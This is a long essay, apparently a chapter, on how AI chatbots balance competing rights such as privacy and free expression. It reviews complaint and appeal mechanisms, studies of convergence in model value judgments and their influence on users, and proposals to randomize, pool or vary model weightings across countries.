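The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that people affected by automated government decisions have a clear path to review and be told plainly that a machine was involved. It also recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts, that the government consider a body to audit those rules and algorithms, and that tribunal decisions with important legal conclusions be published.

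A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its president must publish such decisions and tell ministers about systemic faults, and can refer an important case to a senior panel whose ruling other members must take into account. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend, which Carney could not do. Kyrou, the judge who headed the old tribunal, thinks these powers would have forced a resolution by March 2017, but admits that a department could try to avoid a ruling by settling the case.

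An AI company can also settle quietly. If the plumber complains, it can block answers about him and leave the weighting unchanged. He would be satisfied, but nobody else would learn that his complaint was justified.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta applies one set of rules to what billions of people post on Facebook and Instagram, and it relies heavily on software to enforce them. Its Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020, is the closest existing thing to an appeal court for such rules. The members, who come from many countries, choose cases from users' appeals, check whether Meta's restrictions were necessary and proportionate under human rights law, and publish their reasons, including any minority views. Meta must follow their decision about a particular post, but it only has to respond publicly to their recommendations about the underlying rule.

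In 2022 the Board received nearly 1.3 million appeals and decided about a dozen cases, according to its annual report. That is about one decision for every 100,000 appeals, so almost none of the people who complained got a remedy from the Board.

It does better as a way of revising a rule. Meta used to forbid users to post other people's home addresses unless the addresses were already public. In February 2022, after Meta had asked for advice, the Board recommended ending that exception, partly because people can do much more harm with an address once it circulates on Facebook. Meta agreed. The conflict was close to that of the plumber, whose conviction is also "already public" in an old newspaper report, and one opinion changed the rule for users everywhere, which no national court could have done.

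The limits of the arrangement became obvious in January 2025, when Meta relaxed its hateful conduct rules and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board later criticised it for acting hastily. Legislatures can also override courts, but voters can remove the legislators who do so.

### Complaints to AI developers

The developers of the leading chatbots handle individual complaints and general revisions through separate channels, and little connects the two.

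Users can rate an answer or report it. A person described in an answer can ask OpenAI to correct or remove personal information in ChatGPT's output, though the company says in its privacy policy that it may not be able to correct every inaccuracy. In the European Union, that person can also complain to a data protection authority and then go to court. But they first have to discover the problem. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, discovered it by asking ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint for him in 2025.

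Even when a remedy comes, it may be crude. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison for bribery. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to print his name. This protected Hood from the false story, but it also blocked true information about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood. It did nothing to protect other people with the same complaint.

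AI companies make revisions at the level of written principles. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, several times since 2024. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, having asked earlier Claude models for comments, and said it expected to keep revising it. Both documents give reasons that outsiders can criticise, which is a clear improvement on an unwritten weighting. But neither provides a way for the plumber to be heard or makes the result of his complaint a precedent for other people.

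Caputo also describes experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic in which ordinary people deliberated about the values models should follow, but notes that neither company had fully built the results into its models.

According to Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden "Alignment Discretion" Shaping AI Behavior*, Buyl and colleagues want developers to treat the process more like a legal system. Developers would publish rules for applying their principles, document the discretionary choices in their training data, and provide ways for people to review and correct them. For complaints, the equivalent would be a public record, with names removed, of each objection, the company's decision and its reasons. A former offender in another town could then cite the plumber's case, and a researcher who read a few hundred entries could see whether the company was correcting its weighting or just blocking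 names.

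## Whether AI makes value judgments more alike across society

Appeals, complaints and dissents all begin with someone who would have decided a case differently. Critics of AI fear that such people will become rarer, because so many people now bring their questions to a handful of chatbots. The fear combines four claims:

1. A single model gives a narrower range of answers than people do.
2. Models from different companies give much the same answers.
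3. People who use these models come to judge more alike.
4. Their narrower judgments feed back into law, social norms and the data that companies use to train later models.

Each of these claims could be true without the next one being true. If every chatbot were rigid but no two agreed, the views of people who use different products might diverge. If all chatbots agreed but people ignored them, society would stay as divided as before. There is also less evidence for each claim than for the one before it.

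### Reasonable amounts

When the law leaves a balance to ordinary judgment, the standard is often what is "reasonable". For example, a landlord who wants to make repairs must give reasonable notice, a standard that balances the tenant's privacy against the landlord's need to enter. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonableness to 500 people and to 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, all from 2024 and 2025. Every question asked for a number, such as hours of notice or days of detention. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable and the rest gave the ideal amount, so the comparison with the models uses answers from roughly 250 people. Each model answered each question 20 times, in one English wording and without giving reasons.

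The researchers measured spread by the *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance of an answer from the middle one. If five people allow 6, 9, 12, 15 and 30 minutes for a traffic stop, the middle answer is 12 minutes. The five answers are 6, 3, 0, 3 and 18 minutes away from it, and the median of those distances is 3 minutes.

| Question | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
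|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a liable polluter pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

Patel and colleagues report this measure for 22 of the questions. The models' spread was smaller than people's on 13, the same on 4 and larger on 5. Those five were immigration detention, lawyers' fees for a charity, police tracking by GPS without a warrant, time to think over a risky business proposal, and the gap between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage. On the odometer question, the models' spread was 2,000 miles, compared with 100 for people.

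Three statistical tests compared people's answers with models' answers on all 25 questions. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 questions. On most of these the models' answers varied less than people's, but on four the models had the larger median deviation. The overall distribution differed significantly on 23 questions, and on 19 one group tended to give larger numbers than the other.

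These figures pool the answers of all 26 models, so they do not separate how consistent each model is from how much different companies' models agree. The spread of zero on traffic stops still shows that several companies' models agreed, because at least half of the pooled answers were exactly 15 minutes and no company supplied more than six of the 26 models. A wide spread is harder to interpret, because the answers may differ between models or vary within each model.

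Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. But California law presumes 24 hours to be reasonable notice, and the models have probably learned this, which may be a simpler explanation. Similarly, US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. A model that answers 90 days may be repeating the statute without weighing liberty against border control.

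This matters for the study's other main finding, that the models leaned towards government and, less clearly, towards companies. They allowed longer traffic stops, longer waits for trial and twice as much GPS tracking as people did. They also accepted 12-month bans on former employees working for a competitor, while people accepted 6 months. If the models were partly repeating existing law, the lean is in the law as much as in the models. Patel and colleagues call the pattern preliminary and did not write the questions to detect it. But they say that no median was wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold difference on detention.

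Some of the variation in people's answers may come from carelessness. Participants spent an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds on the survey, or about 16 seconds a question. A model is no worse for lacking that kind of variation. In the survey, the models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of everyone else. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers, the models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women.

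### Agreement between companies

A more direct way to test whether models weigh considerations alike is to see how they combine conflicting ones. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from nine providers this way. The models repeatedly chose the morally better of two people, each described by one act, and the researchers turned the choices into ratings like those of chess players. They then repeated the exercise with people described by two acts.

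The sum of the ratings of the two acts predicted most of a person's rating, but every model departed from simple addition in the same way. Suppose one person has done something heroic and something slightly wrong, while another has done two small kindnesses. Even when the ratings of the acts added up to almost the same total, all ten models, across providers, tended to rate the first person higher, by 35 points on average. This is a slight preference, since a 35-point lead in chess ratings means winning about 55% of games.

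Across 160 such descriptions, any two models' ratings correlated at 0.94 on average. Much of this agreement comes from how the models rate single acts, since nearly everyone puts rescuing a stranger above punching a friend. But after the researchers removed what each model's ratings of single acts predicted, the remainders still correlated at 0.57. The companies' models therefore rank single acts similarly and also combine them in partly the same way.

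Twenty-five people judged ten of the comparisons. When one person's acts were clearly better in total, 91% of the participants' choices matched the models'. On five comparisons between a flawed hero and a mildly kind person, only 62% matched, while all ten models' ratings favoured the same person in each comparison. This contrast may overstate how much more the models agree than people do, because it compares the models' average ratings with individual people's votes. A majority of people sided with the models on each of the five, so the average judgments of ten groups of people might have been nearly as unanimous.

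*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) needs to be read with similar care. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write assessments of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek then graded the assessments against the Court's own reasoning. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for grades of how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had handled each step was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. But the models' grades correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

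Raina and colleagues infer that the models share a pattern that differs from the human one. That may be right, but the graders were marking essays rather than deciding cases. Alpha also makes the students look more divided than they were, because it counts only agreement beyond chance, and most of their grades were at the top of the scale, where chance alone produces a lot of agreement. The students' grades were within a point of one another 87% of the time. On conciseness, the models agreed no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11).

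GPT-5.4's own verdicts were narrow in another way. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, and under two of three sets of instructions GPT-5.4 was right exactly as often as it would have been by always answering "violation". Raina and colleagues describe a bias towards the more common outcome, which here would work against governments. But the models in the reasonableness survey leaned towards governments, so the evidence does not show that models consistently favour or oppose the state.

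Models from different companies also favour similar values when giving everyday advice. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o labelled the value behind each option. All three models put exploration and personal growth above benevolence and connection, which ranked last overall. All three would probably encourage someone to take an exciting job far from their friends. The researchers did not compare the models' choices with people's, so forum users might have had the same priorities.

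### How alike is too alike?

The best-known evidence of sameness concerns writing rather than values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They used software that converts texts into numbers to score how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from two different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

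These scores mean little without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers to the same requests. People might have chosen the river too, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

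The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Models seem to make unusually similar mistakes on tests with right answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that much of this similarity disappears once analysts account for some questions being harder than others. But they estimate difficulty from the models' own failures, so comparing only similar models can hide how alike they are. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found little agreement beyond what question difficulty explained, but the excess reappeared as they added other companies' models.

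If every model agrees on an easy value question, such as whether torture is worse than a parking fine, that is not evidence of a hivemind. The informative questions are those on which thoughtful people disagree, and researchers have compared models' answers with those of a proper human sample on few of them.

Jiang and colleagues also found a possible reason why models give a narrower range of answers to those questions. They had 25 people rate each answer and compared the ratings with those of the automated scorers that developers use in training. The scorers matched people less well where people disagreed, and also where people thought several answers were about equally good. A model trained on such scores may learn to prefer one answer where people would have accepted several.

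### From chatbots to their users

A chatbot can influence people without making their views more alike. Suppose one person thinks 5 days of immigration detention is reasonable, another thinks 10 and a third thinks 30, and each discusses the question with a chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | Their views afterwards (days) | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades nobody | 5, 10, 30 | 25 |
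| Persuades each to accept ten more days | 15, 20, 40 | 25 |
| Moves each halfway towards 90 days | 47.5, 50, 60 | 12.5 |
| Encourages the strictest and the most lenient | 2, 10, 45 | 43 |

Only the third chatbot brings users' views closer together. The fourth agrees with whatever each user already thinks and so drives them apart. An experiment that reports only average opinions before and after a conversation can show that a chatbot persuades, but it cannot distinguish between these cases.

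There is reasonable evidence that AI can influence how people answer moral dilemmas. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered with no outside influence. Others first heard answers that went against the usual choice, from actors posing as fellow participants, from a supposed AI that gave only its answer, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of reasoning. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The "AI" was a set of recordings. Participants answered aloud straight after hearing it, so some may have gone along without changing their minds.

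Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, checked whether such changes last. They asked 53 people to rate wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated a wrong above 5 and for strictness when they had rated it below 5. The harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1 after the conversation and 7.0 two weeks later. The mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings barely changed after neutral conversations. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that few noticed it was trying to persuade them.

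The gap between harsh and mild ratings thus shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. This is the clearest case of narrowing in these experiments, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to pull people towards the middle. Extreme ratings also tend to become less extreme when people rate a second time, though Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out.

Instructions can also pull people in opposite directions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) randomly assigned people to a model that reasoned from duties, a model that reasoned from consequences, or no model. It reports that the models changed users' moral inclinations, and it also tested whether the changes carried over to their views on public policy. If companies built models with different moral outlooks, their customers' moral views might therefore diverge. The models' influence makes people more alike only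 if the models agree, so the evidence on agreement between companies matters here as well.

Other findings suggest that AI's influence has limits. In a field study of military ethics, *Robots in the moral loop*, robot advisers swayed people's choices as effectively as human advisers did, but people often moved back towards their original preferences when they heard different advice. This is reassuring only if people can get different advice, which they could not if every adviser relied on similar models.

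People are also somewhat reluctant to take moral advice from a machine. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants at first preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas. The figure rose to 47% once they had seen how good the advice was, and to about 54% when they did not know it came from an AI. The reluctance may therefore fade with experience. Warnings can also help people resist AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning beforehand gave people some protection against a chatbot that tried to change their views.

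The results on politics are less clear. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that chatbots reduced polarization when they defied expectations, by disagreeing with the user's own party or agreeing from the other side. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), the effect on how people felt about their opponents depended on the design of the conversation, mainly on how it assigned the sides of the argument, and not just on the presence of an AI. People can dislike their opponents less and still disagree with them just as much.

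The claim that everyday chatbot use makes people's values more alike is plausible but unproven. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows people who use ordinary chatbots and similar people who don't over many months, and measures how much judgments differ within each group at the start and at the end.

### Back into law and training data

Even a weak influence can matter if it is repeated. If people moved a tenth of the way towards the same answer every year and nothing pushed them apart, their disagreement would shrink to about 35% of its original size in ten years (0.9¹⁰). Family, religion and party politics do push people apart, so this calculation is not a forecast, but it shows why an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot settle whether AI makes value judgments more alike.

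AI answers can feed back into the law in several ways. The law judges what is reasonable partly by what people usually do. If a chatbot tells landlords to give 24 hours' notice, that becomes the custom, and a court may then treat the custom as evidence of what is reasonable. Judges may also consult AI models directly. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge quoted by Patel and colleagues, wrote in 2024 that he had first thought it ludicrous to use them to interpret legal texts but was now "a pretty firm 'maybe.'"

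Constitutional courts sometimes treat broad agreement as a reason for a ruling. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court counted 30 states that did not allow the execution of people for crimes they had committed as minors, and took this as evidence of a national consensus against it. The European Court of Human Rights tends to leave governments less leeway when European states broadly agree. These courts assume that the agreement reflects what people in different places have concluded for themselves. If many people had instead copied one weighting from a shared source, a court could mistake their agreement for the independent judgment of many societies.

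*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. There is little evidence so far of the whole loop. The paper models this process mathematically and reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after OpenAI released new versions of GPT. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, which could reduce diversity without changing anyone's beliefs.

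Part of the loop may already exist. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers as a baseline for the models' answers, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of what the crowdworkers submitted. Developers who pay people for examples or ratings face the same risk. A company could train its next model on the judgments of earlier models while believing they came from people, even if nobody's values had changed.

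### Schools, newspapers and supreme courts

Other influences made people think alike before chatbots did. Schools teach the same curriculum to millions of children, television once gave whole countries the same evening news, and a supreme court deliberately settles disagreements. Most people accept these influences, so a critic of chatbots has to explain how chatbots are different.

AI differs from schools and courts partly in how easily the public can see its value judgments. Parents can read a textbook, and a supreme court publishes its reasons along with the dissents. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can discover how a chatbot weighs values only by testing it. The influence of schools and courts also mostly stops at national borders. German and American law balance privacy against press freedom differently, and each country can see how the other's approach works. A few companies'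 models serve both countries, although variation by language makes their influence less uniform than it might be.

The objection still has some force, because the effect of a chatbot depends on what it replaces. Someone who gets their opinions from one newspaper can ask a chatbot for the other side. If everyone in a village used to follow the same priest, a chatbot with moderately narrow views might make the village's views more varied. Studies that compare models with a broad sample of people don't measure this effect, because people don't usually get moral advice from such a sample.

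Some convergence is also moral progress. Far fewer people defend slavery than did two centuries ago, for example. But it is hard to distinguish this kind of agreement from the kind that spreads only because everyone uses the same product. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a possible test. It uses deliberative polls, where citizens discuss policy proposals after receiving balanced information, as its standard and tests whether conversations with a model change people's opinions in the same way. If they do, the model may be giving people reasons that they would also accept from one another.

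That test would be especially useful in the middle band, where the available reasons don't favour one weighting. Good deliberation on these questions should leave many people divided, though perhaps better informed. If a chatbot produced agreement on such a question, something other than the reasons must have caused it.

Another reply is that users can steer a model toward different answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings, such as asking the model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Users also have to know that the model has a usual answer to steer away from. A customer who asks whether to hire a plumber with an old conviction is unlikely to ask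 the chatbot to answer as someone who believes in second chances. Developers who wanted such variety could build it into their products without relying on users.

### What disappears with disagreement

Less disagreement would help people predict one another and quarrel less. But if disagreement shrinks for no good reason, agreement stops being evidence that a judgment is correct. Suppose eleven people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all eleven repeat what the same chatbot told them, and the chatbot is also right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Their unanimous vote looks more convincing, but it carries no more information than the chatbot's answer alone.

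Where there is no right answer, the loss falls on people whom the shared weighting treats badly. The plumber's conviction may become known whatever the chatbots do, but he can still earn a living if some of his neighbours think eighteen honest years matter more than one theft. If they have all learned to give the theft more weight, nobody will hire him, and nobody will argue his side when the town discusses whether old convictions should stay public.

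People who hold the common view also lose something when nobody challenges it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that such an opinion becomes a "dead dogma", held without understanding the reasons for it. This is especially likely with a weighting of rights, because every weighting sacrifices something, and people who never meet anyone with a different one may forget the sacrifice.

Self-government also suffers when voters take their value judgments from AI. British voters can replace the Parliament that decides when a conviction becomes spent. But if they relied on a chatbot's view of how long a theft should count against someone, the company behind the chatbot would help choose the rule that Parliament later imposed on the company. Nobody would have given the company that power, and voting for someone else would not remove it, because voters would still be using the company's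 weighting of the rights involved.

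## Randomizing, pooling or dividing the weighting

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot, and all ten do equally well on every test question with a known answer. When a customer asks about the plumber's old conviction, seven versions withhold it and three reveal it. If the company releases only one version, that version's weighting decides every case like his. The company could instead pick a version at random for each case, let all ten vote, or use different versions for different countries or users. Each option reduces reliance on a single weighting, but may bring back some of the arbitrariness that a single weighting removed.

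### Drawing lots

Creel and Hellman, who worry about applicants whom every employer rejects, favour choosing at random among models. Training often produces several models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. In their example, one hiring model accepts every qualified applicant except Juan, and another accepts every one except Alice. An employer who picks a model at random for each decision gives both a chance and loses little or no accuracy. As Hedden and Raghavan report, Creel has since argued that people whom every employer shuts out could reasonably reject the system that does this if an alternative with few drawbacks would shut out fewer people.

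The plumber's privacy depends largely on how often the company draws. If it draws a new version for every question, each customer has a 30% chance of an answer, and after ten customers have asked, the chance that at least one has learned of the conviction is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). To protect anyone, the company would have to draw once for each person and keep to the result. About 30% of people like the plumber would then have their convictions revealed to everyone who asked, while the rest would have theirs withheld from everyone.

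Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness can require a draw. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it, for example because they need or deserve it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney and a doctor simply picks one of them, the other's claim has counted for nothing. A draw at least gives the loser a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Broome thinks that a slightly weaker claim should also get a chance, so the odds should follow the strength of the claims:

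chance of winning = strength of the claim / total strength of all the claims

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery is sometimes very unfair. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other a 1% chance, the second should not get it by luck. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims win outright and only those near the cut-off enter the draw. In one of their simulations with several decision-makers, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit led to a fall of more than 20% in the share of people rejected by every decision-maker.

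This argument probably does not extend to rights. Broome distinguishes rights from claims because a right directly settles what ought to happen, however strong other people's claims are. Jain and colleagues themselves oppose randomizing criminal verdicts, because a court should judge each defendant without comparing them to others. If the law clearly protects the plumber, a 30% chance of exposure is a 30% chance of wronging him. Scarcity justifies a draw for kidneys, but there is no such scarcity here.

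The objection is weaker in the middle band, where neither the plumber nor the customer has a right that settles the matter. The chatbot either reveals the conviction or doesn't, so the two can't divide what is at stake, just as two patients can't share one kidney. If their interests are equal, a fair draw seems a respectable way to decide.

But the company would need to know how strong the claims are before it could set the odds. With the customer's interest fixed at 2 on Alexy's scale, Broome's rule gives these results:

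| Grade for the plumber's privacy | Plumber's chance of protection |
|---|---|
| 4 (serious) | 4/6, or 67% |
| 2 (moderate) | 2/4, or 50% |
| 1 (light) | 1/3, or 33% |

People already disagreed about the grades, and the draw turns that disagreement into one about odds. Hedden and Raghavan add that Broome finds weighted lotteries plausible but gives no argument for them, and that fairness may require the stronger claim to win. If so, a draw is fair only when the claims are exactly equal, and nobody can establish that for most cases in the middle band.

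A draw therefore does little to remedy the lack of reasons, though using one is more honest than pretending that the reasons favour one side. It also brings back unequal treatment, because two plumbers with identical histories can get different outcomes, much as under Dworkin's checkerboard laws. However, both had the same chance, which litigants cannot be sure of when courts assign judges at random. Jain and colleagues point out that social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes of human inconsistency on marginalized groups, whereas a designed lottery can have fair odds.

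Randomizing does the most harm to review. An auditor could check that the company ran the draw honestly, but the plumber would have nothing to argue about in his own case. The company would only have to say that he lost the draw, whereas a court that rules against him has to explain why.

### Letting several models vote

Since seven of the ten versions refuse, the company could follow the majority and refuse every time. Plumbers in the same position would then get the same result. If the question has a right answer, the majority vote may also be more accurate than the individual versions, as long as their mistakes are largely independent. The ensemble in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation did well because its members' errors were independent by design.

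Real models' mistakes are not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while its best member scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel, once by 6.5 percentage points.

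Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' mistakes, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models of the same kind would never raise this figure above about 2.6 (1/0.391). Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike, and keeping only the best model from each family did not help either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten openly available models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random start of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

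The same thing happens with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Human panels may do better. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the comparison favours people, because the majority human answer was counted as correct. If all the models read an ambiguous sentence in one defensible way and most people read it another way, the models appear to share a mistake. The estimate also treats people as interchangeable, which removes any quirks that particular people share.

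*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results for mixed panels. On a mathematics contest, panels drawn from different model families beat repeated answers from a single model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. This is compatible with Kohli's result because the panels were compared with their average member, not their best. The average may be the fairer comparison for conflicts between rights, because a developer needs an answer key to identify the best model, and settled law provides one for clear cases at most. A company that does not know which model to trust may therefore gain something by pooling several.

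A vote also cannot produce an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% rate was more than twice that predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although it rests on only 17 problems.

Comparing models two at a time can miss such shared blind spots. Suppose models A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and model C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three then look independent, yet all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three truly independent models would. If C were instead wrong exactly when A and B differed, every pair would still look independent, but the three would never all fail together. To learn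 how often all the models would wrongly expose people like the plumber, a developer has to test them all together.

### Training models to fail differently

Perhaps developers could train models whose mistakes overlap less. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) is a theoretical study of how a developer with only one dataset could train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails.

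Some failures come from chance within training, such as the random numbers the training procedure uses. Training again with new random numbers can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that usually make the same prediction about a person when the data change but the random numbers stay the same. Let q be the chance that a single model fails this person, ρ the largest chance that new data would change the prediction, and k the number of models. If q is below one half, then for all but a fraction √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that all k models fail is at most

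(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10%, ρ at 0.01% and three models, the limit is 0.21³, or about 0.9%, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. But methods with such a small ρ need a lot of data.

Other failures come from gaps in the data. If the raters never saw a question about someone who had lived honestly for decades after a crime, every model trained on their ratings may fail the plumber in the same way. Training more models on the same ratings would not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can reduce such failures. Splitting the data can help if each part contains some relevant examples. Two models trained on separate parts, each with a 10% chance of failing him, would both fail only 1% of the time. However, each model would learn from less data and may be less accurate.

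This theory covers only yes-or-no questions with right answers, and Cohen and colleagues leave training that directly penalizes shared mistakes to future work. The theory's goal also suits the customer better than the plumber, because she needs only one chatbot to get her case right, while he needs all of them to protect him. If the models vote before anyone sees an answer, however, more varied mistakes can protect him too.

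### What a vote cannot settle

In the middle band, a vote can't cancel out the models' mistakes because there are none. If seven of ten models refuse, that gives no reason to prefer privacy unless the majority has some authority to decide. People may accept a majority vote among citizens because each citizen has an equal claim to a say. The ten versions of a chatbot have no such claim, and the company chose which versions to include.

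A vote may also lack a coherent weighting. Suppose three models each rank three interests consistently:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Privacy | Free expression | Safety |
| Model B | Free expression | Safety | Privacy |
| Model C | Safety | Privacy | Free expression |

Two of the three put privacy above free expression, two put free expression above safety, and two put safety above privacy. The panel's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Every plumber with the same facts would still get the same answer, but the company could not defend the panel's decisions as applying one set of priorities.

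Pooling helps with review if the company records the votes. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% of the time otherwise. A split is a useful warning, and the company could send divided cases to a person. Unanimity is less reassuring than it looks, because the unanimous panel was still wrong 9.1% of the time, and independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. The plumber could also cite a vote of seven to three as evidence that his case was contestable, much as a litigant cites a dissent. But the seven may have voted for different reasons, which would leave him with no shared argument to attack.

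### Different balances in different countries

A company could have its AI balance rights differently in each country. The European Court of Human Rights permits something similar through the margin of appreciation, the leeway it gives national authorities. The court's classic explanation of this margin comes from the *Handyside case* of 1976, which concerned a schoolbook that was written for readers aged 12 to 18 and included a frank section on sex. An English court convicted the publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws, and the authorities seized and destroyed hundreds of copies. Authorities in Northern Ireland, the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands took no action against the book, and nobody was convicted over it in Scotland.

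Handyside argued that the English measures were unnecessary because other authorities had left the book alone. The Court disagreed, because European countries had no uniform conception of morals and national authorities were generally better placed to judge local needs through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". Even if the other authorities had good reasons not to act, England could have had a real need to do so. The Court still reviewed whether England's reasons were relevant and sufficient and whether its measures were proportionate.

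The Court has since accepted different outcomes about old convictions. In *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany* (2018), two men who had served sentences for murdering a famous actor wanted news archives to remove their names. The German courts refused, and the European Court found no violation of the men's right to privacy. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), Belgian courts had ordered a newspaper to remove a driver's name from an online report of a fatal accident he had caused years before. The Court found no violation of the newspaper's freedom of expression. The facts of the cases also differed, since the murder of a celebrity attracts more lasting interest than a road accident. But in both, the Court gave weight to how the national courts had balanced the rights.

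By contrast, the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, rejects the margin of appreciation as a way to assess the scope of free expression (General Comment 34, 2011, paragraph 36). A state that restricts expression must show specifically what threat led it to do so. The Committee once allowed states a margin of discretion over public morals, and *From ‘Margin of Discretion’ to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination* (Nugraha, 2021) examines how it moved away from that position.

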